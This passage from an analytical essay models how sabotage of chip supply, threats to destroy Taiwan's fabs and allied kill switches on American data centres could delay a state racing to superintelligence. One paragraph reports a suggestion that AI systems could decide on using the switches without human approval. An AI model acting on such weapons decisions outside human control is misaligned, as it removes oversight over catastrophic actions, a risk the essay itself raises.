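Destroying even 90% of a country's existing compute causes only a short delay, because each year adds more compute than the year before. Early on, the maximum delay from cutting off the supply of new chips is almost ten times as long. But this advantage fades at about the time AI systems become obviously powerful, because the leader has by then installed most of the chips it needs. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model causes a delay of more than three years, even one that combines strikes on existing data centres with the loss of chip factories and continued attacks on new compute.

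The government could also take over surviving chips and give them to its leading AI company. Under the model's assumptions, the company receives 90% of them and uses them all for research. This almost cancels the effect of some large attacks. After a smaller attack on chip production, the company could have more compute for research than it would have had without the attack.

These results depend on a forecast of very rapid software progress and on the assumption that the leader keeps building data centres at the planned rate. The delays could be longer than estimated if algorithms improve more slowly, because losing chips would matter for longer, or if investors are frightened off. The model predicts a delay instead of a permanent halt, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that sabotage might slow down the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to stop AI progress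 permanently.

A self-destruction threat is less useful against an AI leader if losing the plants would delay the leader only briefly, because L, the leader's loss, is then smaller. In the earlier formula, the attacker stays out if p > (N + C) / (C + L). An AI leader that cuts off an ally does not capture the ally's plants, so C is zero and the threshold is N / L. Suppose the leader gains 2 by cutting off the ally and loses 2 for each year of delay. With a three-year delay, L is 6, and the leader would hold back if it saw more than a 33% chance of losing the plants. With an 18-month delay, L is 3 and the threshold rises to 67%. If the delay is a year or less, even the certain loss of the plants would not deter the leader.

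L could be larger than the delay alone suggests. Losing Taiwan's fabs would also damage the rest of the American economy, as the estimates of a worldwide chip shortage show. In a close race, even a short delay might end the American lead. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney think American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. If the loss of Taiwanese chips delayed the United States by two years and China by one, China could move ahead. Washington would have good reason to fear that, but so would a democratic ally, and the ally would therefore be less willing to carry out the threat.

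The effect would also depend on what the middle power destroyed. Without ASML's factories, existing fabs could keep making chips until they needed new machines or spare parts, so the leader might lose little for some time. Destroying data centres would take effect immediately, but the leader could replace the chips in them. Forethought recommends that middle powers build secure data centres with American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. A threat to shut these down might persuade a company to keep its promise, but the model gives little reason to think it would stop the American government from developing superintelligence.

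The threat would be hardest to believe when it could do the most harm. Early in the development of AI, destroying the fabs could delay the leading state for a long time, but a middle power would have little evidence that its independence was in danger. Later, the middle power might become desperate enough to destroy them, but the leading state would already have enough chips to recover quickly.

### Giving allies a switch on American data centres

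A kill switch on American data centres would let allies punish the United States without destroying their own plants. Forethought proposes one as part of a deal in which middle powers keep supplying chips and Washington keeps giving them access to its best AI. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need the chips and could break its promise. The allies could then destroy its data centres. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks governments would consider it only after they understood how much power superintelligence could bring.

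The United States would suffer most of the harm if an ally used the switch. The ally would still have its plants, so it would weigh only the benefit of denial against the harm from retaliation. In the earlier example these were 60 and 15, so it would gain 45 by acting. Retaliation for an attack on American data centres would probably do more harm than the example assumes, and if that harm exceeded 60, the ally would do better not to attack. If Washington agreed to the switch in advance, retaliation might be harder to justify, but it would still be possible.

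Washington would need a strong reason to accept this risk. Suppose it values allied chips at 30 in its competition with China and sees a 5% chance that an ally or a hacker would destroy data centres worth 200 even though Washington had kept its promise. The expected loss from the switch is 10, so the deal is worth 20 to Washington. But if Washington believes the allies will sell it the chips anyway, it has no reason to accept the switch. The allies would first have to convince it that they might stop selling, and the ASML interviews suggest this would be difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the world's chip factories as being in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". If that is right, the clients lack the leverage to demand a switch.

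An American president might be unable to agree to such a deal even if he wanted to. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear disputes over property. Friedman was criticising a larger plan, but the same obstacles would apply here.

That plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario written as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. If the agreement collapses, each country can destroy the compute the other has built since signing, using kill switches among other means, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's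 reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

Washington might accept this arrangement because Beijing would take the same risk. A middle power has few advanced data centres to offer in exchange for its switch, so it would have to offer chips or political support instead.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives several reasons to doubt that such switches would work when a country needed them. The country breaking the agreement might secretly disable the switches, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its AI models elsewhere before losing the chips. If the other side took several days to notice or respond, superintelligence might already exist by then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that as compute grows, countries have less time to respond to a violation after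 detecting it.

If chips were designed to stop working unless they received a regular message, the threat would still work even if Washington cut communications. However, a broken cable could shut them down by mistake, as with a similar mechanism for Taiwan's plants. An ally would probably find it easier to withhold the messages than to bomb the sites, because it could start sending them again.

Allies would notice quickly if Washington cut off their AI completely, but they might not notice if it gave them older models and kept the newest for itself. An ally that had been cut off completely would have no access left to lose by using the switch. If the cutoff were only partial, the ally's companies and hospitals might still depend on the data centres it was threatening to destroy, and Washington could restrict access a little more each time the ally failed to act.

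The allies would also have to decide who could use the switch. If five countries had to agree, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing when Washington broke its promise, all five would agree only about 33% of the time. If any one of them could use it alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the United States would face about a 5% chance a year of losing its data centres without having broken the deal.

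Forethought is most worried that countries with working switches would choose not to use them. Under *AI 2040*, a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return, and might also have to destroy factories and robots to stop the rival from rebuilding. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could decide whether to use the switches without human approval, which would bring back the problems of a doomsday machine. An ally with a switch on American data centres would have less of its own to lose, but it would still be attacking its protector and could persuade itself to wait for negotiations.

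Forethought also proposes that middle powers press the United States to design superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries. This safeguard would not require anyone to destroy data centres, but it would be very hard to verify, because the United States might retrain the AI or build another without the restriction. Forethought advises middle powers to start pressing early, since they will lose influence as the United States moves further ahead.
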